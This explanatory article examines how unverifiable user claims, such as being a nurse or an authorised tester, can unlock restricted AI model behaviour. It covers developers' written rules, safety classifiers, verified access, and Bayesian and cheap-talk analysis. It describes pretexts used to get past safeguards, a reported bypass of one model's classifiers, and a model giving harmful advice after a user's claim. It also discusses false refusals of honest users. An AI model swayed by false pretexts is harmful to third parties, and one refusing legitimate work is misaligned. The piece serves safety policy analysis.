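# When unverifiable user claims unlock restricted AI model behaviour

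## How can a user's claim change what an AI model will do?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a stranger's computer. Many other requests are harder to judge, because the answer would help a nurse or a security engineer but would equally help someone planning harm. People who send such requests often say that they are nurses, or that the computer's owner has hired them to test it. Sometimes the model then gives an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

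An explanation like this is usually an unverifiable claim, a user's statement about who they are, what they are allowed to do or why they are asking, which the model cannot check when it answers. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on its published rules for model behaviour, that an assistant has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation, what the user intends, or which protections exist outside the model. An exception is a rule or habit by which a model gives help it would otherwise refuse, because of something the user has said or shown. The exception loosens a safeguard, which is anything that stops or limits harmful help.

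### Where a claim takes effect

A user's claim can change what an AI model will do by affecting how the model interprets the conversation, the output of a classifier that scans the conversation, or the permissions attached to the user's account.

The model produces its answer from all the text in front of it, including the user's claim. The claim can affect the reply without anything first checking whether it is true. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model trained either to comply or to refuse, two requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. It answered one in full and refused the other, whose phrasing hinted a little more at harmful use. Neither request contained a claim about a profession or a permission, so the example doesn't test the effect of such claims. But a claim of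 this kind is a far more explicit signal than the difference in phrasing, so one would expect it to affect a model like o3 at least as much.

A user's claim can also make a model more restrictive. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model refuses a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the request is for general information that the policy otherwise allows. A stated intent to do harm is no easier to verify than a harmless explanation, but people have much less reason to invent one. Developers can also tell a model to ignore a claim. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the standing instructions that the company places before conversations with Claude. In 2025, these included an instruction to refuse to write or explain code that could be used maliciously, even if the user claimed an educational purpose.

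A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that scans requests or answers and can block them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. They detect potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks during the interaction and stop the model from responding, and an older model takes over the request. The effect a claim can have depends on what the developer has trained the classifier to detect. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the classifiers on Fable 5.2, the November version, block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points), the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and most biology research. A tester who truthfully mentions the owner's consent is therefore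 still describing a blocked task.

Account permissions take effect before the conversation starts. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is similar, and is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use before permitting its models to give them more detailed answers in sensitive areas. Applicants to both programmes still make claims, but they make them to people who have time to check them. This is the idea behind verified access, in which a developer places fewer restrictions on users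 whose identity, employer or work it has checked in advance.

These mechanisms can be hard for users to tell apart because all of them can end in a refusal or a weaker answer. This can also make the effect of a claim harder to measure. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle risky cybersecurity tasks, checks for a block by the provider before it checks for a refusal by the model. If a request to Claude Opus 5.5 trips the provider's filter and falls back to the older Opus 5, the test records a refusal. Without this check, a tester might conclude that the model had discounted a user's claim when a filter had stopped the request, or might credit Opus 5.5 with an answer that came from Opus 5.

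### What people claim, and what anyone could check

Most claims fall into four kinds.

| Kind of claim | A harmless example | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | A user says she is a pharmacist and asks about the storage of a medicine | A public register of licences, where one exists |
| Authorisation | A user says a shop owner has agreed to a security test of the shop's website | The owner's confirmation, or a signed contract |
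| Purpose | A user says he needs a believable burglary for a detective novel | Nothing directly |
| Status | A user says she is an adult and asks for a cocktail recipe | An identity document |

A licence is the easiest of these to look up, and a model with web access might find the register entry. But the entry shows only that a pharmacist of that name exists. To establish that the pharmacist is the person typing, the developer needs some link between the account and the named individual. Authorisation takes more work because somebody else has to confirm it. That person must have the power to do so, and the confirmation must cover the right system and dates.

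A user's status, such as age or nationality, may be impossible to check during a conversation even though it is a matter of record. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Fable 5 returned to general users on July 1. Almost every adult can prove their nationality given a few days and a passport scanner, but a chatbot has to respond within seconds.

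There is no record to check a user's intentions against, and no third party can vouch for them with certainty. The only evidence is indirect, such as whether the rest of the conversation fits the stated purpose or what the same account asked for last week. Vetting schemes mostly examine the user instead. Anthropic says that when it exempted some users from its classifiers, its staff examined by hand whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy, and how it protected its information. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), a proposal from outside the AI companies, combines tiers of access based on a tool's risk with checks that its users are legitimate. An employee of an honest institution is less likely to have a harmful purpose, but could still have one on a given day.

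In practice, users often make several claims at once. "I'm a nurse and I'm asking to protect a patient" combines a profession, which somebody could check, with a purpose, which nobody can. The claim about the profession makes the purpose more believable, even though confirming the user's nursing licence would not verify the purpose.

### Dual-use requests

A user's claim matters most when the request is ambiguous. A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Yuan and colleagues class such requests between benign and malicious, since they seem legitimate but could do harm, depending on how much operational detail the answer contains. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.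 A drug developer or a poisoner could ask about those components, and you can't tell from the topic alone which one is asking. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 115 groups of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one underlying task. A model counts as safe on a group only if it gives a safe answer to all three. Models with similar average safety could differ a good deal on this stricter measure, because an average over unrelated questions can't show whether a model changes its answer when only the apparent intent changes. Models failed most often on requests involving hazardous substances and private data.

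### The two errors

When a user attaches a claim to a dual-use request, a model can err by helping someone who is lying or by refusing someone who is telling the truth and has a legitimate request, which is a false refusal. Both users may type identical words, and a model that has only those words has no basis for treating them differently. Making the model stricter means it helps fewer liars but also refuses more honest users.

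Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, a "safety margin" that makes harmful requests less likely to get through. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would also flag harmless coding work more often. The biology safeguards were even stricter at launch, blocking almost every query. An update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer blocks overall than its predecessor, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before.

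If that view is right, the newer classifiers are better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones, not just more lenient. The number of blocks can't show this, because a more lenient classifier would also block less. The average block rate can also mislead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most sessions have nothing to do with biology. A biologist using the model for work at that time would have been blocked almost constantly.

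False refusals are also easier to notice, because the person refused knows it was a mistake and can complain. When a model helps a liar, the conversation looks like a success, and the developer may learn otherwise only if later monitoring exposes the user or the harm comes to light. Helping a liar can also do much more damage. Anthropic justified its strict launch settings in biology by saying that misuse there could be catastrophic.

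A model can be trained to give a safe, partial answer instead of either complying fully or refusing. The safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues introduced scores each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with the product, *r* = *h* × *s*. For illustration, a complete but dangerous answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0, a careful general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, and a curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1. The training thus pushes the model towards the careful general answer, whoever is asking. In a controlled comparison, it made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety on plainly malicious requests about the same. It also leaves less for a user's claim to unlock, though a claim can still have some influence because the scoring considers the request as well as the answer.

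Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, because they could still reveal mechanisms or weak points. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often.

### A nurse asks about drug combinations

Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse and asks which medicines are dangerous together, and in what amounts. If she is telling the truth, a full answer may protect a patient, but a person who wants to harm a relative could send the same message.

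If the model accepts the claim, both the nurse and the poisoner get the information they need. If it refuses, the poisoner has to look elsewhere, which may be easy or hard depending on what a search engine turns up, while the nurse loses time and perhaps relies on memory. A partial answer could name the combinations to avoid, describe the warning signs and refer her to the hospital pharmacist, while leaving out the amounts. That would be enough for a nurse who wanted to double-check a prescription, but not for one who needed the amounts. The claim matters only for the amounts, since patient leaflets already warn the public about many interactions.

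The nurse's profession might not matter. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it said that everyday health questions would pass far more often and that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks, but toxicology questions still went to a less capable model. A question about dangerous combinations could be treated as either clinical or toxicological, depending on a few words. If it were treated as toxicological, she would still get a reply, but from the weaker model. A vetted hospital account might spare her from having to explain herself, but not if she is asking from her own phone.

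### Why compare this with policing?

Police officers also unlock powers by giving reasons. In the United States, an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts, short of proof, that point to crime. The officer usually supplies these facts, and a supervisor or judge who reviews the stop months later may have little evidence besides the officer's account. But the officer has a name, a badge and an employer, which many chatbot users lack or can hide. The comparison is useful because, where forces keep records of searches, researchers can compare the reasons officers gave with what the officers found. An AI developer seldom learns whether a user who claimed to be a nurse was telling the truth.

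## What do developers' written rules say about claims the model cannot check?

The rulebooks that AI developers write for their models are the nearest equivalent to the statutes and court rulings that police officers use to judge which reasons justify a search. OpenAI released its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024 and has since revised it several times. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft released its own rulebook that September, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The Model Spec is especially useful on claims because OpenAI illustrates its rules with short sample conversations and marks each reply as compliant or as a violation.

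A rule can tell the model to ignore an unverifiable claim, let the model weigh it along with everything else in the conversation, or have the model disregard what users say about themselves and act only on what the developer has established by other means, such as an age check. OpenAI uses all three approaches, depending mainly on what the user asks for. In the 2025 versions of the Spec, the first two cover most requests, roughly as follows.

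| What the user asks for | Effect of an innocent explanation | Effect of a stated harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | None | None, since the model refuses anyway |
| Detailed steps for making weapons or drugs; private data about people | None | None on the outcome, though the refusal may be blunter |
| Erotica or gore | Can count, if the request fits an accepted context | Refusal, if the aim is illicit |
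| Anything else that is ambiguous | Seldom needed, since the model assumes good intentions | Refusal |

### Where no explanation helps

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model not to give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities. Its example is a recipe for methamphetamine. The model can give anyone a general overview of the drug and its dangers, but not precise quantities, temperatures or durations, even for a historical or informational purpose. A chemistry teacher and a would-be manufacturer therefore get the same answer, however they explain their request.

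The rule on private information is similar. If a user asks for a mayor's phone number, the model should give the office line, but it should refuse if the user then asks for the mayor's personal number. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) added to the sample refusal an offer to help the user get in touch through official channels if they explain why they want to. The user's stated reason now affects which alternative the model suggests, but it still can't unlock the personal number.

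OpenAI's most explicit statement on claims is that there is no "good cause" exception for restricted content (the dangerous instructions and private data above) or for sensitive content such as erotica and gore. The statement comes from a passage about text that users supply. The model may translate, summarise or reformat such text even when it would have refused to write it, because a user who already has the material gains little from a translation. But it may not add disallowed material of its own, including by filling in missing parts or correcting dangerous details, even when the user's purpose looks like genuine research. For example, the model could translate an extremist pamphlet that a researcher uploads in Arabic, but it couldn't write a new one for the researcher to study.

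In the same passage, OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the rights and permissions to provide the text they upload. In one example, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it, even though the user hasn't claimed to have the students' consent or the school's permission. OpenAI explains that its terms of use forbid violating other people's rights, and that the model often lacks the context to judge. It says it may take further precautions outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity. A user can therefore have the model process existing personal data without giving a reason, although saying it's for research doesn't entitle them to new restricted material.

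OpenAI's rules on political persuasion bar messages tailored to sway a particular person, even if the user claims to be that person. In the sample conversation, a 41-year-old father of two says he is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. Although he appears to consent to being persuaded, the model should give him only neutral information and general arguments. OpenAI's reason is that a user could otherwise get around the rule by posing as the person they hoped to influence.

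Users can also present a claim as an argument against the rule itself. OpenAI gives the example of a user who warns that thousands of people will die unless the model obeys. The model should not let this change how it interprets a higher-ranking rule, and should generally decline to debate the point. Under this provision, a strict rule still applies even if the emergency is real, just as it would if the user claimed a job title.

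These strict rules are at the top of what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Instructions from businesses that build products on OpenAI's models come next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines that context alone can override. A hospital that builds a chatbot can therefore give the model instructions that outrank those of the chatbot's users, but it can't lift the strict rules. Its higher rank also doesn't make its description of its users true, and that description may be no easier to check than the users' own claims. OpenAI points out that the model can't know whether the business and the user are separate people. Someone who builds a tool for personal use, for example, writes both sets of messages.

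### Where context can count

The rule on erotica and gore is looser. In April 2025 the model could produce them in scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where such material is appropriate, and OpenAI's introduction to the rule also mentions educational and medical contexts. These contexts are most likely part of the rule itself, so they don't contradict the denial of a good-cause exception, which covers sensitive content by name. "Good cause" would then mean some further reason a user might offer for going beyond the rule. A surgeon who wants a description of a wound for trainees is within the rule, but someone who wants pages of torture and adds that it is for research is not. Both users supply a context, so the model has to judge whether the material they want fits it.

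Claims the model cannot check are easier to handle when the user's stated purpose shapes the answer. In a sample conversation that OpenAI added in October 2025, a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model should give a short quotation, label it as propaganda and criticise it. Giving the quotation alone would break the rules. A user who lied about wanting to learn would get only a single line of propaganda and a rebuttal, which would be of little use for recruitment. The model should refuse to write a full recruitment pamphlet even with a disclaimer, presumably because anyone can remove the disclaimer.

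A user's claim to be skilled can also affect the answer. OpenAI tells the model to consider how much skill the user would need to stay safe. In one example, a user on a video call holds up a chainsaw and asks how it works. The model should say that it is assuming the user is a beginner, since the subject hasn't come up before, and recommend professional guidance. A user who mentioned being an experienced forester would presumably get a more direct answer. Believing such a claim is fairly safe because a user who lies about their skill is the person most likely to get hurt.

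In another example, a user says, "I operate a small retail store", and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should list common methods without explaining in detail how to carry them out, but it should refuse a request for tips on getting away with shoplifting. It's hard to tell how much the user's claim affects the answer, because the two requests also ask for different things, and OpenAI's stated principle concerns how the user frames the request. The question about prevention might well get the same answer without the claim. OpenAI concedes that a thief could use the list, calls this "not ideal", and says that withholding all knowledge with a possible bad use would be impractical.

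### Assuming good intentions, and not asking

For most ambiguous requests, the user doesn't need to claim anything. In the first version of its Model Spec, OpenAI listed "assume best intentions" among the model's default behaviours, alongside asking clarifying questions when necessary. By April 2025 it had made the assumption a rule that users and businesses cannot override. When a request has both acceptable and unacceptable readings, the model should choose an acceptable one and not judge the user. Somebody who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders may lawfully trade their own firm's shares. The change fits the aim OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) to let people explore and debate ideas with AI "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping protections against real harm.

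OpenAI also tells the model never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The model may still ask questions that help it understand the task. The provision doesn't include a reason, but an obvious one is that the answer would be another unverifiable claim. A person planning harm would deny it, and would know from the question that a denial was wanted.

Follow-up questions can, however, help expose false claims. An honest security tester can easily say which system the client wants tested and when the work ends, while someone who has made up a client may stumble. Pharmacists and locksmiths routinely ask questions like these. On a plain reading, OpenAI's ban covers such questions whenever the answer would decide whether the model helps or refuses. The ban spares honest users an interrogation, but it also means the model must judge from whatever the user volunteers.

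Two sample requests about the volume of a bomb show how these provisions fit together. One user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should apply the school formula, *V* = (4/3)π*r*³, which gives about 4.19 cubic metres. A second user asks for help building the bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, and the model should refuse. OpenAI also marks it as a violation to ask the first user whether they really mean to build a bomb, or to tell the second user that the model can't help with bombs but then give the volume of a sphere that size.

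### Why does an admission count for more than an excuse?

If a user admits harmful intent, the model may thus refuse to give information that is harmless by itself. A claim of good intent has a much narrower effect. It can't unlock restricted content, and it adds little to ordinary ambiguous requests, because users who say nothing already get the benefit of the doubt. It matters mainly for sensitive content and for requests like the shopkeeper's, where the explanation changes what the user seems to be asking for.

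One justification is that admissions are better evidence because, as the previous section noted, people have little reason to invent a harmful purpose. But people do joke, vent and write fiction, and OpenAI makes some allowance for this. If a user writes that they want to shoot someone but doesn't ask for help, the model should suggest talking to somebody they trust, and OpenAI counts a bare refusal as a minor fault. A worrying signal doesn't have to be an admission. In an example from October 2025, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The model should respond with concern and point the user to a crisis line, even though they have said nothing about self-harm.

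Preventing harm is a weaker justification for refusing. Refusing to calculate the volume of a sphere doesn't stop the user, who could find the formula in any geometry textbook or ask again without mentioning the explosives. Refusing might cause some delay when the information is harder to find, but a rule triggered by confessions applies mostly to careless people, since careful people wouldn't confess.

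OpenAI justifies refusing by saying that helping after an admission "would be an implicit endorsement" of the illicit behaviour, but this doesn't quite explain the examples. If endorsement were the only problem, the model could condemn the plan and then give the volume, yet OpenAI treats a nearly identical reply as a violation. Complicity seems a better description of the problem, and it is a reason to refuse whether or not refusing prevents anything. A locksmith does nothing wrong by teaching a public class on locks, but shouldn't go on teaching a student who has just announced a burglary, even if the student could learn the rest from a library book.

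Complicity also explains why a false excuse troubles OpenAI less. If somebody poses as a shopkeeper to get the list of shoplifting methods, OpenAI regards this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and says it may act against the user's account. Most of the blame passes to the liar, but the harm to a shop that loses stock is the same. Shifting the blame is tolerable for shoplifting, where the losses are small and the methods are common knowledge. It would be a poor defence after an attack with a biological weapon, and OpenAI doesn't rely on it there.

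The shopkeeper's claim is no more credible than that of the 41-year-old father. OpenAI's reason in the father's case was that anyone can pretend to be the person they want to manipulate, but anyone can pretend to own a shop too. Whether a claim may count therefore has to depend on how much damage a false one would do and how easily the user could get the same help elsewhere, rather than on credibility. The Spec's categories of content roughly sort requests by those two things in advance, so that the model doesn't have to estimate them in every conversation.

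### What changed after April 2025

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules still allowed no exception for a good cause, and still told the model to assume good intentions and not to ask about intent. It changed the style of many refusals. In the April version, the model was to give a one-line apology to a user who asked how to build a remotely detonated bomb. In the October version, it was to decline and then offer to discuss how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as consumer electronics. OpenAI kept the one-line refusal for a question about multiplying a dangerous pathogen, and noted that "a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent". The user in that example doesn't admit to malicious intent, so the model has to infer it from the request.

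Admitting harmful intent doesn't always lead to a flat refusal. One sample user says he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and is running out of ideas. The April reply was a flat refusal. In October, the model was supposed to decline to write taunts about anyone's identity and offer jokes that put nobody down. The admission still rules out what the user asked for, but how blunt the model should be seems to depend on how serious the harm is.

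For claims about status, the more important change was that OpenAI split the top level of its chain of command in two. Root rules are fixed for everyone. System rules sit just below them, and only OpenAI, not users or outside businesses, can vary them by product or by user characteristics such as age. OpenAI moved the rule on erotica and gore to the system level, so a user can't switch it off by typing "I'm an adult" into the chat, although OpenAI could do so for an account it believes belongs to an adult.

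Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. A copy of the December text on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, includes a provision under which the system may tell the model to apply these principles in a particular conversation. SQ Magazine reported that GPT-5.2, released at the same time, introduced technology for predicting a user's age. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager may have to show a document to correct the error. Both the prediction and the document check happen outside the conversation, and their results carry more authority with the model than the user's word. Verified access for scientists and security testers works the same way, with stronger checks.

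The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. It reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer.

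Memory across conversations could make claims matter more. If a user mentioned working as a nurse three months ago and has asked about shift patterns and wound dressings ever since, the model has much more evidence than a single sentence would provide. Nobody has checked the user's nursing licence, and a liar could build up the same history, but that would take time, and most people who lie to a chatbot probably won't bother. Storing a claim also adds a risk, because the model may come to treat something the user once said as an established fact.

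Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous one. The red lines, OpenAI's list of harms that its models must never facilitate, are unchanged, and the chain of command is fundamentally the same. The strict rules on restricted content have therefore probably survived in substance, even if particular sentences have changed. Under the new guidance on context, as Mowshowitz reads it, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. On that reading, a nurse's history could help the model interpret an unclear question about medicines, but shouldn't change how it interprets a clear one.

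The main criticism in that comparison is that in many of the new examples, several reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The 2025 bomb examples have a similar weakness, since they are clear only because the user either confesses or gives no sign of any intent. Neither user offers an innocent explanation that might be false, so the examples give little guidance on a case like the nurse's question about drug combinations.

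### Anthropic's approach

In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the constitution as a detailed account of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, with a thorough explanation of its reasons. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and accepts that Claude may not always live up to it. Constantin quotes a similar admission from OpenAI that its models do not yet "fully" reflect its Model Spec. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has, if anything, widened.

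A model that follows a rule such as "no good-cause exception" is predictable, and a user can't talk it out of the rule by inventing a better story, but it will also refuse a toxicologist with an excellent reason. A model that relies on judgement can take the toxicologist's whole conversation into account, but a persuasive liar can also deceive it.

Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude's judgement alone, however. Its 2025 instruction to disregard claims of an educational purpose when the code could be malicious is as strict as anything in OpenAI's Spec. For the riskiest work in security and biology, much of the restriction comes from Anthropic's classifiers and the application process for Mythos, where an explanation typed into the chat makes little difference. The constitution alone therefore gives an incomplete picture of what a claim can unlock.

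## How much should a claim count if anyone can make it?

The developers' rules leave open how much weight the model should give a user's claim in a case like the nurse's question about drug combinations. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, a claim's weight depends on how much more often honest users make it than dishonest ones do, however believable it sounds.

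### A thousand identical requests

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same dual-use request. Of these, 950 have a legitimate purpose and 50 mean harm, so the base rate (the share of senders who mean harm) is 5%. Suppose also that 60% of the benign users mention a professional purpose, but only 10% of the malicious ones do, perhaps because the others haven't thought to. These figures are invented.

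Suppose 570 benign users and 5 malicious ones make the claim, so 0.9% of claimants mean harm. Of the 425 users who don't make it, 45, or 10.6%, mean harm. A model given these figures would be right to trust the claimants more, even though it couldn't check any of their claims.

Before anyone makes a claim, the odds that a user is benign are 19 to one. Benign users are six times as likely as malicious users to make the claim (60% against 10%), so the odds for those who make it rise to 19 × 6 = 114 to one. Benign users are less than half as likely to stay silent (40% against 90%), so the odds for those who do fall to about 8.4 to one.

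If every malicious user now learns to state a professional purpose, 620 people make the claim, and 50 of them, or 8.1%, mean harm. That is above the 5% base rate, so the claim is now slight evidence against the person who makes it, although no honest user has changed their behaviour. The 380 users who say nothing are all benign. A model that adjusted for this would favour silent users, and malicious users would then go quiet again. If malicious users can switch freely, the switching stops only when the model treats users who make the claim the same as those who don't, which means ignoring the claim.

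Yuan and colleagues note that people trying to get round a model's safeguards already often hide a harmful aim behind a pretext such as security research or coursework. The more a claim unlocks, the more reason people have to make it falsely and to tell others that it works. A developer who measured the 10% figure and loosened a rule because of it would therefore change the figure.

### Adding the stakes

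Even a 0.9% chance of malice is too high for some requests, and 10.6% is acceptable for others. Helping a group of users is worthwhile if the total benefit to its benign members exceeds the total harm done by its malicious ones. This means the harm per misuse must be less than the benefit per legitimate use multiplied by the number of benign users for each malicious one.

In the example, before the liars adapt, the model should therefore help users who make the claim if the harm-to-benefit ratio is below 114, and users who don't if it is below about 8.4. The claim changes the decision only when the ratio is between those two figures. At a ratio of 5, where a misuse does five times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the model should help everybody. At a ratio of 1,000, it should refuse everybody, including the 570 honest professionals.

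If each legitimate use provides one unit of benefit and each malicious use does 50 units of harm, serving only the claimants yields 570 − (5 × 50) = +320 units before the liars adapt. Once all 50 liars make the claim, it yields 570 − (50 × 50) = −1,930. This is worse than the −1,550 from having no safeguard and helping all 1,000 users, because the exception now turns away 380 honest users and no malicious ones. The exception still has a small net benefit with 11 liars among the claimants, but it does net harm with 12.

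The band between the two thresholds narrows as more malicious users make the claim.

| Share of malicious users who make the claim | Benign users per malicious user, among claimants | Benign users per malicious user, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 38 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| 60% | 19 | 19 |
| 100% | 11.4 | No malicious users left |

An unverifiable claim matters only for requests in a middle band of harm, and that band shrinks as more liars learn to make the claim. Once 60% of liars make it, the same rate as honest users, the band is gone.

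A different base rate would move the band without changing its proportions. If only one sender in 1,000 meant harm, the claim would matter at ratios between 444 and 5,994, still a 13.5-fold range. Developers rarely know the base rate for a given request, and they know even less about the harm from a misuse, so nobody can place a real request very precisely on this scale. The scale still makes sense of OpenAI's rules, under which no explanation unlocks detailed weapons instructions, most everyday questions need no explanation, and context matters mainly for requests in between.

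Taking claims into account has drawbacks in the lower part of the band. At a ratio of 12, for example, a model that ignored claims would help all 1,000 users, since 12 is below 19. A model that took claims into account would refuse the 425 who hadn't explained themselves, even though nine in ten of them are honest. Refusing them may be arithmetically right, but it conflicts with OpenAI's rule that the model should assume good intentions, and everyone would learn to add an explanation.

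### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The more similar their preferences are, the more information the message can, in a certain sense, carry.

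*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and miserable in the demanding one with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

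The nurse and the poisoner are in the second situation. The nurse isn't trying to deceive anyone, but her word loses its value because the poisoner also wants to be taken for a nurse. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes the extreme case, in which the sender's gain is always the receiver's loss. Talk then leaves both sides no better off than if the sender had sent random messages.

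Between these extremes, vague claims can be informative even when precise ones can't. Suppose Sally's ability can take any value, and she wants the employer to think it a little higher than it is. If the employer believed exact figures, she would inflate hers slightly. If the employer recognises only a few broad grades, claiming the next grade up may get her a job she couldn't cope with, so she reports her grade honestly. A user who mentions their expertise to get a more technical answer is in much the same position. Someone with school chemistry might exaggerate slightly, but has little use for an explanation pitched at a professor.

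Farrell and Rabin concede that real people lie less than the theory predicts. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little, even when lying would earn them money. This makes the example above, in which only 10% of malicious users make a false claim, more plausible. But most participants in experiments aren't planning to hurt anyone, and someone planning a poisoning probably won't hesitate to lie to a chatbot. The finding is more reassuring about curious or mildly dishonest users, who may account for much of the misuse of low-risk requests.

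A costly act may distinguish people when their claims can't. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers workers worth either 1 or 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everybody else. Less productive workers won't get the required education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, and more productive workers will if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

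A signal separates honest users from liars when it is harder for liars to send. Anyone can type a sentence about being a nurse in a few seconds, whether or not it is true. A subscription fee doesn't separate them either, because a liar pays the same as a nurse. A hospital email address works better, since a nurse already has one and a liar would have to steal or borrow it. Spence also shows that raising an education requirement beyond what is needed to separate workers only hurts the more productive ones. By the same logic, a developer should ask honest users for no more proof than it takes to deter liars.

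Spence's employer also has the advantage of eventually finding out how good each worker is, so it can correct its beliefs before hiring the next ones. An AI developer seldom finds out who was lying, so it could go on believing the 10% figure long after every liar had learned to make the claim.

### One message, one reply

Unlike a pharmacist deciding whether to believe one customer, a model that gets the same words from 620 people can't tell which 50 are lying, so whatever it does for one sender it in effect does for all. Models vary their replies somewhat at random, but the variation doesn't favour the honest. A reply is therefore better thought of as a policy towards everyone who sends that message, and the model can choose it by considering what would happen if they all received it.

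In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 declined to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but listed them for a user who said they expected to be treated that way. They prove that, in one broad class of conflicts, no answer can help every sincere user without also helping insincere ones.

The proof concerns games between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players can do only limited calculations, and an AI with no such limits gives advice that both can read. Finding the attacker's best strategy from scratch may be too hard for the attacker. But anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier. So if the AI always tells the defender enough to play perfectly, it always tells the attacker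 enough as well. The AI can avoid this only by giving the defender less than perfect help or by finding out who is asking.

A simpler game in the same paper quantifies the loss. A treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and if both find it, each gets ½. With no advice, each can expect ½. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average rises to ¾, but if it tells both players, the defender's average stays at ½.

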